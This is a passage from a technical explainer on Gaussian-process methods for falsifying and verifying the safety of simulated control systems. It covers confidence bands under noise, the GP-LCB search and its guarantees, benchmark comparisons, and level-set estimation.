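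For a single input, nobody can improve on the sharper bound without further assumptions. When B = 3, there is a function with norm exactly 3 that scores 1 at both tested inputs and −0.53 at input 1. The smoothest function that scores 1, 0 and 1 at the three inputs has norm 2.24, so a tester can verify input 1 if the assumed B is below 2.24 but not if it is above. Every function that fits the two scores has a norm of at least 1.33, so a tester who had assumed B = 1.3 would learn from these runs that the assumption was false.

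A correct norm bound may still be of little use. The sine-cosine function satisfies the bound B = 4 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and a length-scale of 1. But with the ten tests at 0.5, 1.5, …, 9.5, the sharper bound puts the lower limit below zero midway between every pair of neighbouring tests. Even at w = 7, where the true score is 1.40, the limit is −0.31. Knowing that the slope is at most 1 was enough to verify 97.4% of the range from the same ten scores. The norm bound allows much steeper functions, as long as they are steep only over short intervals.

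### What noise adds

Many simulators return different scores for the same input. The observed score is then y = f(w) + ε, where f(w) is the average score at w and ε is noise. A band around f limits only the average, so individual runs can still fail where the lower limit is positive. A tester who needs every run to pass has to treat the sources of randomness, such as sensor errors, as part of the input. Doing so also removes the noise.

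The usual assumption is that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large values are at least as rare as for a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in absolute value satisfies this assumption. The formulas for mₙ and σₙ also contain a noise variance, written σ² earlier. The tester chooses this number, and it need not match the true variance, so the rest of this section calls it λ.

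The proof by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, splits the error of the posterior mean into two parts. One is the error that the same formula would make on noise-free scores. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works for it and gives Bσₙ(w). The other is the effect of the noise, which is at most

σₙ(w) · √( εᵀKₙ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ε / λ ),

where ε is now the list of all n noise values. The square root does not contain w. One limit on this single number therefore controls the effect of the noise at every input, which is how the band can cover infinitely many inputs without adding up infinitely many errors.

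The limit depends on the information gain of the tests. For n tests with covariance table Kₙ, this is

Gₙ = ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ).

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) introduced the information gain into the analysis of these methods. The information gain measures how much the tests would reduce the tester's uncertainty about the function. Formally, it is the mutual information between the noisy scores and the function, if the function were a draw from the prior and the noise were Gaussian with variance λ. Like the posterior standard deviation, it depends on the kernel, λ and the locations of the tests, but not on the scores. The maximum information gain, γₙ, is the largest value that any n tests in W could achieve, so it doesn't depend on the scores either.

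With λ = 0.01, one test has an information gain of 2.31. A second test at the same input raises the total to only 2.65, because it averages out some noise. If the second test is instead two length-scales away, the total is 4.61, almost double the gain from one test. For a smooth kernel, later tests soon become largely predictable from earlier ones, so γₙ grows slowly, and it grows faster for rougher kernels.

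### Three bands for noisy scores

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first band of this type. They assumed that the noise never exceeds a known size and set λ to the square of that size. Their multiplier after n tests is

βₙ = √( 2B² + 300γₙ₊₁ ln³((n + 1)/δ) ).

Its weak point is the second term, with its factor of 300 and its cubed logarithm. Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017), in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*, call the bound quite loose. Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with

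βₙ = B + R√( 2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

which holds for any R-sub-Gaussian noise, with λ set slightly above 1. Here B pays for what the function might do between tests, and the rest pays for noise. That second part is proportional to R and grows with the information gain, because tests that can teach the tester more about the function also give noise more ways to distort the estimate. The confidence level matters much less, since δ appears only inside a logarithm.

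A still better band follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*. Fiedler and colleagues, who worked out its explicit form, remark that machine learning researchers have seldom used it. In the notation of this section it is

βₙ = B + (R/√λ) √( 2(Gₙ + ln(1/δ)) ).

The band is valid for any λ the tester fixes in advance. It uses the information gain of the tests actually run, which a computer can evaluate directly, instead of the maximum over all possible tests, which is hard to find.

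The table compares the bands on the two-test example. It assumes that B = 1.5, δ = 0.05, the noise never exceeds 0.1 in size, inputs range from 0 to 10, and both observed scores are again exactly 1.

| Band | λ | Multiplier | Lower limit at input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free, plain bound | 0 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | 378 | −225 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1 | 1.81 | −0.89 |
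| Abbasi-Yadkori | 0.01 | 5.40 | −2.17 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 0.2 | 2.19 | −0.56 |

The multipliers can't be compared on their own, because λ also changes the mean and the standard deviation. A larger λ reduces the allowance for noise, but it also pulls the mean towards zero and leaves more uncertainty between the tests. For these two scores, λ = 0.2 is close to the best choice.

With noise of at most a tenth of the observed score, the tester thus cannot verify input 1 using any of the three bands. Most of that loss comes from the bands' generality. With λ = 0.01, each score has a weight of 0.53 in the mean at input 1, so noise of at most 0.1 can shift that mean by at most 0.106. Subtracting this shift and Bσₙ from the mean gives a guaranteed lower limit of 0.06. However, this allowance for noise does not disappear with more tests, while the allowance in a probabilistic band can. If the tester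 repeats both tests and chooses λ well, Abbasi-Yadkori's band gives a positive lower limit at input 1 after about 90 runs of each test, provided that both average scores stay at 1.

### Why the tester may look at earlier results

The tester picks each input after seeing earlier scores, so the choice of inputs depends on earlier noise. Standard formulas for independent errors therefore no longer apply to εᵀKₙ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ε. The proof instead uses a martingale argument, which is easiest to follow as a betting game. For simplicity, let R = λ = 1.

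A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the noise. The gambler's strategy is a fixed function g, and the stake on the i-th test is g(wᵢ). After n tests the gambler's wealth is

exp( Σᵢ [ g(wᵢ)εᵢ − ½g(wᵢ)² ] ).

The tester chooses wᵢ before the noise εᵢ occurs, so the stake cannot depend on that noise. The sub-Gaussian assumption then guarantees that, whatever happened before, the next test does not raise the gambler's expected wealth, which makes the wealth a supermartingale. This holds however the tester picks inputs, as long as the choice does not use future noise.

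Now divide the starting money among many gamblers, whose strategies are random draws from a Gaussian process with kernel k. Their combined wealth is also a supermartingale, and the average over all the draws has an exact formula:

exp( ½εᵀKₙ(Kₙ + I)⁻¹ε ) / √det(I + Kₙ).

A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the combined wealth stays below 1/δ after every test. Taking logarithms gives

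εᵀKₙ(Kₙ + I)⁻¹ε ≤ 2(Gₙ + ln(1/δ)) for every n.

The band needs this limit on the noise. The word "ever" means that the limit holds after every test, so the tester can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. The proof uses the Gaussian process to spread the bets and does not assume that the system's scores are drawn from it.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári had proved an inequality of this kind for linear models in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). Chowdhury and Gopalan extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, which RKHSs usually are. They also added a second layer of random bets to handle repeated tests at the same input, which leave Kₙ without an inverse.

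Some tests return only pass or fail. In *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025) model such outcomes by passing f through a link function, for example an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. They point out that the earlier inequalities then include a factor that depends on the flattest part of the curve. For a safety tester that factor could be very large, since the usual S-shaped curve has a slope of only about 0.001 where the failure probability is 0.1%. Metelli and colleagues prove an inequality that accounts for how the noise varies along the curve and works in infinite dimensions.

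### The band under the random-draw assumption

A tester who treats f as a draw from the prior does not need B. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the posterior already accounts for how the tester chose the tests. The tester still has to make the error bound hold at many inputs and many points in time at once.

For a finite set of inputs, Srinivas and colleagues add up the error probabilities. With N inputs, the multiplier for the prediction before the n-th test is √(2 ln(Nπ²n²/6δ)). For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 4.6 at the first test and 6.3 at the hundredth. The sum diverges for a continuous range, which therefore needs an extra step.

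Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, supply it with a covering. They choose a small distance τ and a finite grid such that every input in W is within τ of a grid point. If the grid has M points, the multiplier √(2 ln(M/δ)) is enough for all of them together. Between grid points, the function, the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation can each change only a little. The band therefore becomes

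|f(w) − mₙ(w)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) σₙ(w) + (L_m + L_f)τ + √(2 ln(M/δ)) ω(τ).

Here L_m and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the posterior mean and of f, and ω(τ) is the most that σₙ can change over a distance τ. The tester can calculate L_m and ω(τ) from the kernel and the test results. L_f may come from physical knowledge of the system. If it doesn't, and the kernel is smooth enough, the tester can use a value that Lederer and colleagues derive from the prior, which holds with a chosen probability.

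That value can be very conservative. With the squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1 and inputs from 0 to 10, the formula gives L_f = 112 at 95% probability, although draws from this prior rarely have slopes much above 3. This has little effect on the error band when the grid is fine. With τ = 0.0001, the term containing L_f adds only 0.011 to the band's width on each side. Making the grid finer increases M, but this widens the band only slightly because M is inside a logarithm.

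For the two-test example with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, this grid has 50,000 points and the multiplier is 5.3. The lower limit at input 1 is about −2.2, compared with −0.14 when the tester uses a multiplier of two to bound the error at that input alone. The formula applies after a fixed number of tests. To cover every number of tests, the tester can divide δ among them, as Srinivas and colleagues do.

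### Whether the price of adaptive testing is avoidable

For a fixed f with bounded norm, noise widens the error bands much less if the choice of tests does not depend on the noise. For suitable kernels, the multiplier then grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. For adaptive tests, the multiplier contains √γₙ, which can grow as a power of n for Matérn kernels. In 2021, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked, as an open problem, whether a better proof could replace √γₙ with a power of a logarithm. Lattimore showed in 2023 that this is impossible in a continuous-time version of the problem, but the version with separate tests remained open.

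Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, settled it in November 2026. They proved that in the worst case over kernels, the √γₙ term is unavoidable. Up to constant factors, the best possible multiplier for their kernel is

B + (R/√λ) √( γₙ + ln(1/δ) ),

the same form as the existing bands.

The proof constructs a case in which adaptive testing makes the error as large as the band allows for, up to a constant factor. Each input has two coordinates, a between −1 and 1 and b on a circle. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, and the true function is −Ba. The tests go through equally spaced values of b in the same order twenty times. The rule for choosing a uses the true function, so it can recover the noise in earlier results exactly. At each test, it uses that noise to choose a so as to push the estimate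 of the linear part in one direction. At the input a = 1, b = 0, which is fixed before any test, the error is at least a constant times the full width of the band with probability at least 6/11.

The smoothness parameter s of the periodic kernel determines how fast the band has to widen as the number of tests n increases. The multiplier grows as n^(1/(4s)), which is faster than any power of log n. For s = 1, it doubles when n increases sixteenfold.

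A real tester does not know the true function and has no reason to push the estimate away from it, so the errors in an ordinary search may be much smaller. But a band that must hold for every kernel and every rule for choosing tests has to cover this case too. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the term is necessary for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone, since their construction depends on the added linear part. A narrower band may still exist for these kernels, which are the ones testers mostly use.

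A tester can also avoid the wider bands by choosing tests without using the scores. One such rule is to always test the input with the largest posterior standard deviation, which depends only on where the earlier tests were. If the kernel and λ are fixed in advance, the tester could list every input before the first run, so the narrower bands for non-adaptive tests apply. The disadvantage is that the tester uses as many runs in regions where the scores are well above zero as in regions where they are close to it.

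## Choosing the next test, and knowing when to stop

Ghosh and colleagues always test the input where the lower limit on the safety score is lowest, to avoid wasting runs on clearly safe regions. The limit can be low because the predicted score is low or because the uncertainty is large, so the tests cover both regions that look dangerous and unexplored ones. This kind of rule is usually called GP-LCB, for "lower confidence bound", or GP-UCB when the goal is a maximum. Srinivas and colleagues had already analysed it for ordinary optimization, and Ghosh and colleagues extended it to specifications made of several predicates.

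### One round of the search

The tester first writes the specification as a tree. The leaves are the predicates, and each node above them is a minimum ("and") or a maximum ("or"). A "not" in the middle of the tree would turn lower limits into upper ones. The tester therefore moves every "not" down to the predicates and flips the sign of the predicate's score there. Each predicate gets its own GP, and each round has the same steps:

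1. For each predicate i, the lower limit at an input w is lᵢ(w) = mᵢ(w) − βₙσᵢ(w), where mᵢ and σᵢ are that GP's posterior mean and standard deviation.
2. Passing these limits through the tree gives a combined lower limit, L(w).
3. The tester looks for the input wₙ at which L is lowest. This takes computing time but no runs of the system.
4. If L(wₙ) is above zero, the tester stops and declares the system verified.
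5. Otherwise the tester runs the system at wₙ and scores every predicate. If the combined score is zero or negative, wₙ is a counterexample. If not, the tester updates all the GPs and starts the next round.

The published version runs until the budget runs out or the search converges, then returns the worst score found. This suits a tester who wants the most serious failure rather than just any failure.

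Step 2 works because taking a minimum or a maximum preserves order. If every lᵢ is below the true score of its predicate, then L is below the true safety score.

As an example of the rule, suppose the tester has run the sine-cosine function at the inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. All five scores are positive, and the lowest is 0.79. Each GP has a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, a prior mean of 0.65 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and the multiplier is 2. The table gives the lower limit at three untested inputs, for separate GPs and for one GP fitted to the whole score.

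| Input | Lower limit, separate GPs | Lower limit, one GP | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 | −0.42 | 1.65 |
| 3.96 | −1.03 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| 10 | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.11 |

With separate GPs, the sixth test is at 3.96, where L is lowest over the whole range, and finds the failure. With one GP, the tester tries 10, then 0, and finds the failure on the eighth test.

The two approaches use the same kernel and tests, so their standard deviations are identical and only their means differ. The cosine predicate fails at input 3, and the sine predicate fails at input 5. Separate GPs therefore predict that both predicates will be low in between, with a combined score of about 0.15 at input 3.96. The single GP is fitted only to the larger of the two scores at each input, 0.79 and 0.93, so it predicts 0.78 at 3.96.

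### Earlier methods, and where the split stops working

In 2017, engineers first built Bayesian optimization into a tool for testing cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. They fitted one GP to the whole score. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's results as comparable to those of other optimizers, such as CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search.

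Separate GPs also predate the algorithm above. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat falsification as "domain estimation", which means collecting points from the set of counterexamples. They spread candidate inputs over the search space, use the GPs to estimate the probability that each one fails, and draw the next test at random in proportion to those probabilities. For "A and B", they multiply the two probabilities of passing, which treats the predicates as independent.

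In a toy example, one condition varies smoothly and the other dips in two narrow places. Finding a failure took 17 evaluations on average with a separate GP for each condition, and 55 with a single GP for the combined score. The single GP kept leading the search to an area where the combined score was low but never negative.

Silvetti and colleagues also tested a simulated car with an automatic transmission. One rule was that if the engine stays below 4,000 rpm, the car must stay below 75 km/h for the first ten seconds. Their method found a violation after 8.5 simulations on average, against 13.6 for GP-UCB and 43.1 for the best of three searches that use no GP. It took about twice as much computing time as the others, which matters little when each simulation is slow. Part of the improvement may come from starting with a constant throttle and brake and adding variation over time only as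 the search goes on, which keeps the number of variables small.

Domain estimation has no counterpart to step 4. It stops after a set number of counterexamples or tests. Under the GP, every untested candidate still has some probability of failing, so a search that finds no counterexamples is inconclusive.

A later algorithm, minBO, handles a list of requirements that must all hold. As *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes it, minBO fits one GP per requirement and calculates each one's expected improvement, the average amount by which a new test would beat the lowest score so far. It then runs the test with the largest value. Mathesen and colleagues, who developed minBO, found that it always did at least as well as a similar search that used only the minimum score.

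Some specifications can't be split into predicates that a tester can model separately. Silvetti and colleagues can divide "always (A and B)" into "always A" and "always B", but "always (A or B)" can't be divided this way. The quadcopter rule has this second form, since it requires "battery at least 30%, or height below 3 m" at every instant. A flight that begins at 5 m with a 50% battery, comes down to 2 m, and only then drains its battery to 20% obeys the rule throughout, with a score of 0.2. Splitting the rule into "battery always at least 30%, or height always below 3 m" gives −0.1, a false alarm. The tester must either fit one GP to the flight's whole score, corners included, or use separate GPs for each moment of the flight.

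### When a positive lower limit is a proof

Theorem 1 of Ghosh and colleagues states when the stop in step 4 is justified. It has four premises:

- Each predicate's RKHS norm, for the kernel of its own GP, is at most a known number Bᵢ.
- The measurement noise is R-sub-Gaussian.
- The multiplier is βₙ = ΣBᵢ + 4R√(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣIᵢ), where Iᵢ is the information gain of the tests so far about predicate i.
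- The input wₙ is the true minimizer of L over all of W.

If L(wₙ) is then above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ every input in W has a positive safety score. The first three premises imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bands contain every predicate at every input in every round. When they do, L is a lower bound on the true score at every input, so if the lowest value of L is positive, the true score is positive throughout W.

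If a system is unsafe, the chance that the search ever declares it verified is at most δ. The fraction of verified systems that are unsafe can still be larger than δ. If most of the systems tested are unsafe, and the search rarely gathers enough evidence to verify a safe one, a large share of the certificates could be false.

The multiplier is also larger than necessary because it includes the sum of all the predicates' norm bounds, even when applied to a single predicate. With ten predicates and Bᵢ = 2 for each, βₙ starts at 20. Without noise, each predicate needs only its own bound of 2. With noise, the tester can build ten separate bands and allow each an error probability of δ/10. For δ = 0.05, this raises the logarithm under the square root from 3.0 to 5.3, a small increase compared with the 18 it removes from the multiplier.

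### Whether the search has to end

Theorem 1 would be of little use if L never rose above zero. Theorem 2 rules this out for systems that are safe by some margin. Its central quantity is regret, the gap between the score at a tested input and the lowest score in W. Write f for the safety score, w* for the input where f is lowest, and U for the combined upper limit. If the bands hold, then

L(wₙ) ≤ L(w*) ≤ f(w*) ≤ f(wₙ) ≤ U(wₙ).

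The first inequality holds because wₙ minimizes L, and the third because w* minimizes f. The regret f(wₙ) − f(w*) is therefore at most U(wₙ) − L(wₙ), which in turn is at most twice βₙ times the largest σᵢ at wₙ. A test at an input with a wide band provides a lot of information, and the information gain limits how much n tests can provide in total. The bands at the tested inputs therefore cannot all stay wide. The best test is at least as good as the average one, which gives

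best score found − true minimum ≤ √(Cβₙ²γ/n).

Here C = 8/ln(1 + 1/R²), and γ is the most information that n tests of all the predicates can provide. For kernels whose γ grows slowly enough, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Let n* be the number of tests at which it reaches the tester's chosen tolerance ε.

Ghosh and colleagues print the regret as the true minimum minus the score found, which reverses its sign. That difference is never positive, so it is always below ε, and a value below ε implies nothing about safety. Their derivation works with the order used here, the score found minus the true minimum.

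The theorem keeps the assumptions about norms, noise and exact minimization and adds two conditions. The number of tests must be at least n*, and the lowest true score among the tested inputs must be above ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true minimum is above zero and the system is verified. The tester cannot check the second condition directly when the simulator returns f plus noise.

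In practice the tester can rely on step 4. By the time Theorem 2's conditions hold, at least one tested input has had a band no wider than ε, and since its score was above ε, L was positive there. L was at its lowest at that input, so it was positive everywhere and the tester would have stopped in that round. Theorem 2 guarantees that such a round eventually comes. If the true minimum is 0.1, the tester needs a tolerance below 0.1, and a smaller margin requires more tests. If the minimum is exactly zero, the system counts as unsafe, but the search may never end, because the tester may keep finding small positive scores while a valid lower limit never rises above zero.

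### The search inside the search

The last premise of Theorem 1 is that step 3 finds the lowest value of L over all of W, but L has many local minima. Ghosh and colleagues mention a global search method called DIRECT, but in their experiments they sampled many random inputs and ran a separate local search from each. This usually finds a low value of L, but it cannot rule out a lower one.

If the optimizer misses the lowest point during falsification, the tester runs a slightly less useful test, but any counterexample it finds is still genuine. A certificate, however, depends on finding the lowest point. If the optimizer returns a point where L is 0.02 and misses another where L is −0.3, the tester declares the system verified without a proof. The stated error probability δ does not cover this mistake.

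The problem is easier than the original one because the tester has a formula for L and can evaluate it millions of times without running the system. The tester can also work out how fast L can change from the kernel and the test results. Suppose the system has one input, which ranges from 0 to 10, the slope of L is never steeper than 10, and the lowest value of L on a grid with spacing 0.01 is 0.06. Every point in the range is within 0.005 of a grid point, so L is at least 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 everywhere, and the certificate is sound. A grid is infeasible with a hundred inputs, because even two values per input would give about 10³⁰ points.

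### What the experiments showed

Ghosh and colleagues first compared the two ways of modelling on the sine-cosine function. They ran each search 15 times, with five random starting tests and 50 further rounds per run. With separate GPs, all 15 runs settled on the lowest point in about five rounds. With a single GP, the search took more than 35 rounds, and five runs never reached the lowest point. In the run they plot, the true function lies outside the single GP's 95% band and the search converges on an input with a positive score, so a tester who trusted that band would have missed the failure.

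The next system was a simulated car that starts at 3 m/s and has to brake before an obstacle 5 m away. At each of 100 time steps, the car receives a reading of the obstacle's position with an error of up to half a metre, and these 100 readings are the input. In ten repetitions of 250 tests each, GP search over all 100 readings found the most collisions, followed by versions that compressed the readings into fewer variables, and then random testing. The worst collision was on average 1.4 cm past the obstacle with the full GP search and 0.7 cm with random testing.

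It is surprising that a GP works with 100 inputs, since Ramezani and colleagues consider GP-UCB suitable only up to about ten. The controller in this example is linear apart from a limit on acceleration, so the score may vary with the readings in an unusually simple way. The specification also has only one predicate, so the example does not test the use of separate GPs.

The remaining experiments used controllers trained by reinforcement learning in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. Each search used 200 tests and was repeated ten times. In the Reacher task, a robot arm must reach a target or at least avoid rotating unnecessarily. Six quantities vary, including the target's position. Separate GPs consistently found more counterexamples than a single GP, and random testing found none in three of the ten repetitions. However, the worst failures were almost equally severe, with an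 average score of −0.128 for separate GPs and −0.121 for a single GP.

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The specification requires the car to reach the goal quickly, or else stay near its starting point and within a speed limit. The formula is max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), with one GP for each μ. Separate GPs again found far more counterexamples than the other methods. For one of the two controllers, the single GP found fewer than random testing did. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the single GP modeled the true score so poorly that it led to worse tests than random selection.

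Their averages for the worst failures in this case are −0.5435 for separate GPs, −0.3902 for a single GP and −0.04379 for random testing. They present these as further evidence that the single GP performed poorly, but as printed, it found much worse failures than random testing did. An extra zero in the last figure would explain this. The other two averages have four decimal places, and −0.4379 would mean that random testing found worse failures than the single GP, which would fit their claim.

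Counting counterexamples favours a search that finds one failure and then keeps testing nearby. Two hundred failing tests may all show the same fault, so the count does not measure how many different faults the search found. The experiments support the claim that separate GPs speed up falsification. They provide no evidence about verification in practice, because every system that Ghosh and colleagues tested had failures, and they report no run that ended with a certificate.

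A single GP can do better than random testing. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small disturbances that make a trained controller fail, using one GP for the whole score and expected improvement to choose tests. On all 20 controllers, these tests caused safety violations more often than random tests did. The difference was small for one hopping robot, at 1.97% of GP-chosen tests against 1.71% of random ones, and much larger for one running robot, at 14.54% against 0.90%. To cope with many inputs, they ran the search once, used the results to pick the variables that mattered most, and searched again over those.

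### How GP search compares with other methods now

Ramezani and colleagues explain why developers of falsification tools had paid little attention to Bayesian optimization. Safety scores are often flat over large regions or have jumps, and an ordinary GP then learns little that is reliable. Falsification problems also tend to have many inputs. The 2017 tool dealt with the many inputs by searching a random low-dimensional slice of the input space. This pushes many tests to the edges of the allowed range, and the tester has to guess how many dimensions the slice needs.

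They tried two alternatives. TuRBO fits a GP only within a small region around the best input so far, so that a jump elsewhere does not distort the model. On the hard benchmark problems it clearly improved the search and outperformed traditional optimization methods. The other alternative lets the engineer specify in advance where failures are likely, for instance at the extremes of the input ranges, where many benchmark failures occur. This helped most when there were few simulations. Neither change was designed to give a certificate, and a model fitted only within one region gives no information about the rest of W.

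The annual ARCH-COMP competition allows a broader comparison. Teams run their falsification tools on shared models, ten times per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations each time. The main GP entry is ConBO-LS, which models the dependencies between requirements. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses a language model to propose tests. The table shows results from the 2026 edition (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). Each cell gives the number of successful trials and their average number of simulations.

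| Requirement | Random testing | ConBO-LS (GP) | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10, 1,132 | 10 of 10, 31 | 10 of 10, 1 |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 of 10, 48 | 10 of 10, 37 | 10 of 10, 23 | 10 of 10, 161 |
| Car's speed stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 of 10, 472 | 6 of 10, 782 | 10 of 10, 53 | 9 of 10, 317 |
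| Fuel mixture stays near its target after a throttle jump | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 102 | no result | 10 of 10, 1.3 |
| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 of 10, 576 | 10 of 10, 201 | no result | 10 of 10, 4.8 |

The ConBO-LS figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Its team submitted no new runs in 2026, so these are the 2025 results. It also had to share 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, while the other tools had 1,500 for each. On the car, it searched for violations of ten requirements at once, which may explain some of its poor results there.

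ConBO-LS also begins by sampling 100 inputs before the GP guides the search. Its average of 37 simulations for the gear requirement therefore mostly reflects this initial sample. The fuel-mixture result is much better evidence for GP search, because random testing never found a violation, while ConBO-LS found one in every trial, usually on the first or second test after the initial sample. GP search was less successful on the car. ConBO-LS needed more than 100 simulations on average for five of the car's ten requirements, and random testing did better on four of those five.

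The language model's results depend on the information it has about the system. GLLMPro gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, the requirement and the original signal names. An input called "throttle" suggests an obvious way to make a car exceed a speed limit, and the first test did so in all ten trials. A GP with a standard kernel starts without this information and must learn from the scores that more throttle means more speed. But on the gear requirement, where the failure depends on the timing of several changes, the language model needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. GLLMPro ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

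Other methods use more of the data from each run than a GP fitted to the safety score, which uses one number per predicate and discards the rest of the trajectory. In the 2025 edition, FReaK broke the 120 speed limit in all ten trials, after an average of 4.8 simulations, in the version of the problem where tools may choose the shape of the input signals. ConBO-LS failed in all ten. FReaK builds an approximate model of how the system's state changes over time, calculates which trajectory of that model comes closest to a violation, and runs the corresponding input on the real simulator (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

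Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026, nor does the 2025 report, because each tool did well on some problems and badly on others. A GP is therefore one of several reasonable choices for finding failures, though a poor one on some of these benchmarks. In both years, however, the only tool with probabilistic guarantees about untried inputs was Part-X, which uses GPs.

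## How much of the input space has been verified

When a search finds no counterexample, the tester may want to claim that every input is safe, that the inputs in a specific region are safe, or that unsafe inputs make up at most a given share of the space. For the sine-cosine function, ten tests and a slope limit of 1 left only the inputs between 3.799 and 4.061 unproved. The tester can therefore claim that all inputs outside this interval are safe and that at most 2.6% of the range is unsafe, but not that every input is safe.

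The eleventh test, which found the counterexample at 3.930, scored −0.055. By the same limit on the slope, every input less than 0.055 away must fail too. The range now has three parts:

| Inputs | Status | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.799 and 4.061 to 10 | safe | 97.4% |
| 3.875 to 3.985 | unsafe | 1.1% |
| the two gaps in between | undecided | 1.5% |

The share of inputs that fail must therefore be between 1.1% and 2.6%, and the true value is 1.56%. What the tester had already proved about the rest of the range still holds after the counterexample is found.

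The tester can claim that every input is safe only if the lower limit is above zero throughout W, so even one small undecided patch prevents the claim. This claim matters most when an attacker can choose the inputs or when even one failure would be intolerable.

A claim about a region also needs bounds that hold at every input in it, but the tester can leave difficult parts out of the region. An operator can then restrict the system to that region, for example by grounding a drone when the wind is stronger than in the verified range. Engineers can use the undecided and unsafe parts of the input space to decide what to test or repair next.

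A claim about the share of unsafe inputs suits a regulator or insurer with a target for the failure rate, and random tests can support it without any assumption about smoothness. However, that share equals the failure rate only if all inputs are equally likely. If the sine-cosine system mostly received inputs between 3.8 and 4.1, its failure rate would be far above 2.6%. A verified region can bound the failure rate even when some inputs are more likely than others. If 99.9% of runs fall inside it, at most 0.1% of runs can fail, provided the region is safe. When operating conditions change, the tester only has to recalculate the share of runs inside the region, whereas random tests from the old conditions may no longer be representative.

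### Sorting inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided

Level-set estimation means finding where an unknown function is above a threshold, using as few measurements as possible. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) introduced a GP algorithm for this called LSE. Among other applications, the paper used it to map where chlorophyll, a sign of algae, exceeds a set concentration in Lake Zurich.

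For a safety score, the threshold is zero. After each test, LSE uses the confidence band at every input to classify that input as safe if the whole band is above zero, unsafe if the whole band is below, and undecided if the band crosses zero. The next test goes to the undecided input with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the band. A band from −2 to 2 has an ambiguity of 2, while a band from −0.1 to 2.3 has an ambiguity of only 0.1 because the input is almost settled.

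If the band at some input runs from −2.7 to −0.3, LSE classifies the input as unsafe and does not test it again. It concentrates its tests along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. GP-LCB always tests the input with the lowest lower limit, so it may keep testing an input it has already found to be unsafe, in search of a worse failure.

Gotovos and colleagues prove that LSE eventually classifies every input if the function is a draw from the prior and the set of inputs is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, any input it misclassifies has a score within a chosen tolerance ε of the threshold. Without this tolerance, LSE might never finish, because some scores may lie exactly at the threshold. But with a threshold of zero, the tolerance can let inputs with slightly negative scores into the safe set. A safety tester can prevent this by setting the threshold to ε, so that LSE classifies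 an input as safe only if the lower limit on its score is above zero. LSE then also rejects some inputs that are safe by a small margin.

Gotovos and colleagues multiplied the band's width by a constant 3 in their experiments. For the Lake Zurich map, a grid of 10,000 points, their theorem with δ = 0.05 requires a multiplier of 5.0 at the first test and 6.6 at the hundredth, so it does not cover the maps they made. The experiments still show that LSE needs far fewer tests than a rule that always tests where the GP is most uncertain.

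A tester who mainly wants a large verified region can use the method of Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), which picks the test that should add the most volume to the region above the threshold, according to the GP. A variance term keeps the search exploring even if the prior is wrong. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) drops the restriction to a finite set of inputs. It uses the GP to calculate the confidence that an input is above or below the threshold. This confidence stays near zero at the boundary, however many tests the tester runs there, so the method also needs a tolerance to keep the search from getting stuck.

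### How Part-X divides the space into boxes

LSE fits one GP to the whole input space. Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, divides the space into boxes and fits a separate GP in each. The length-scale can then differ from box to box, and a jump in one box does not distort the predictions in another. Part-X begins with a single undecided box, the whole space, and repeats these steps:

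1. It cuts each undecided box into equal parts, usually two, across a randomly chosen side.
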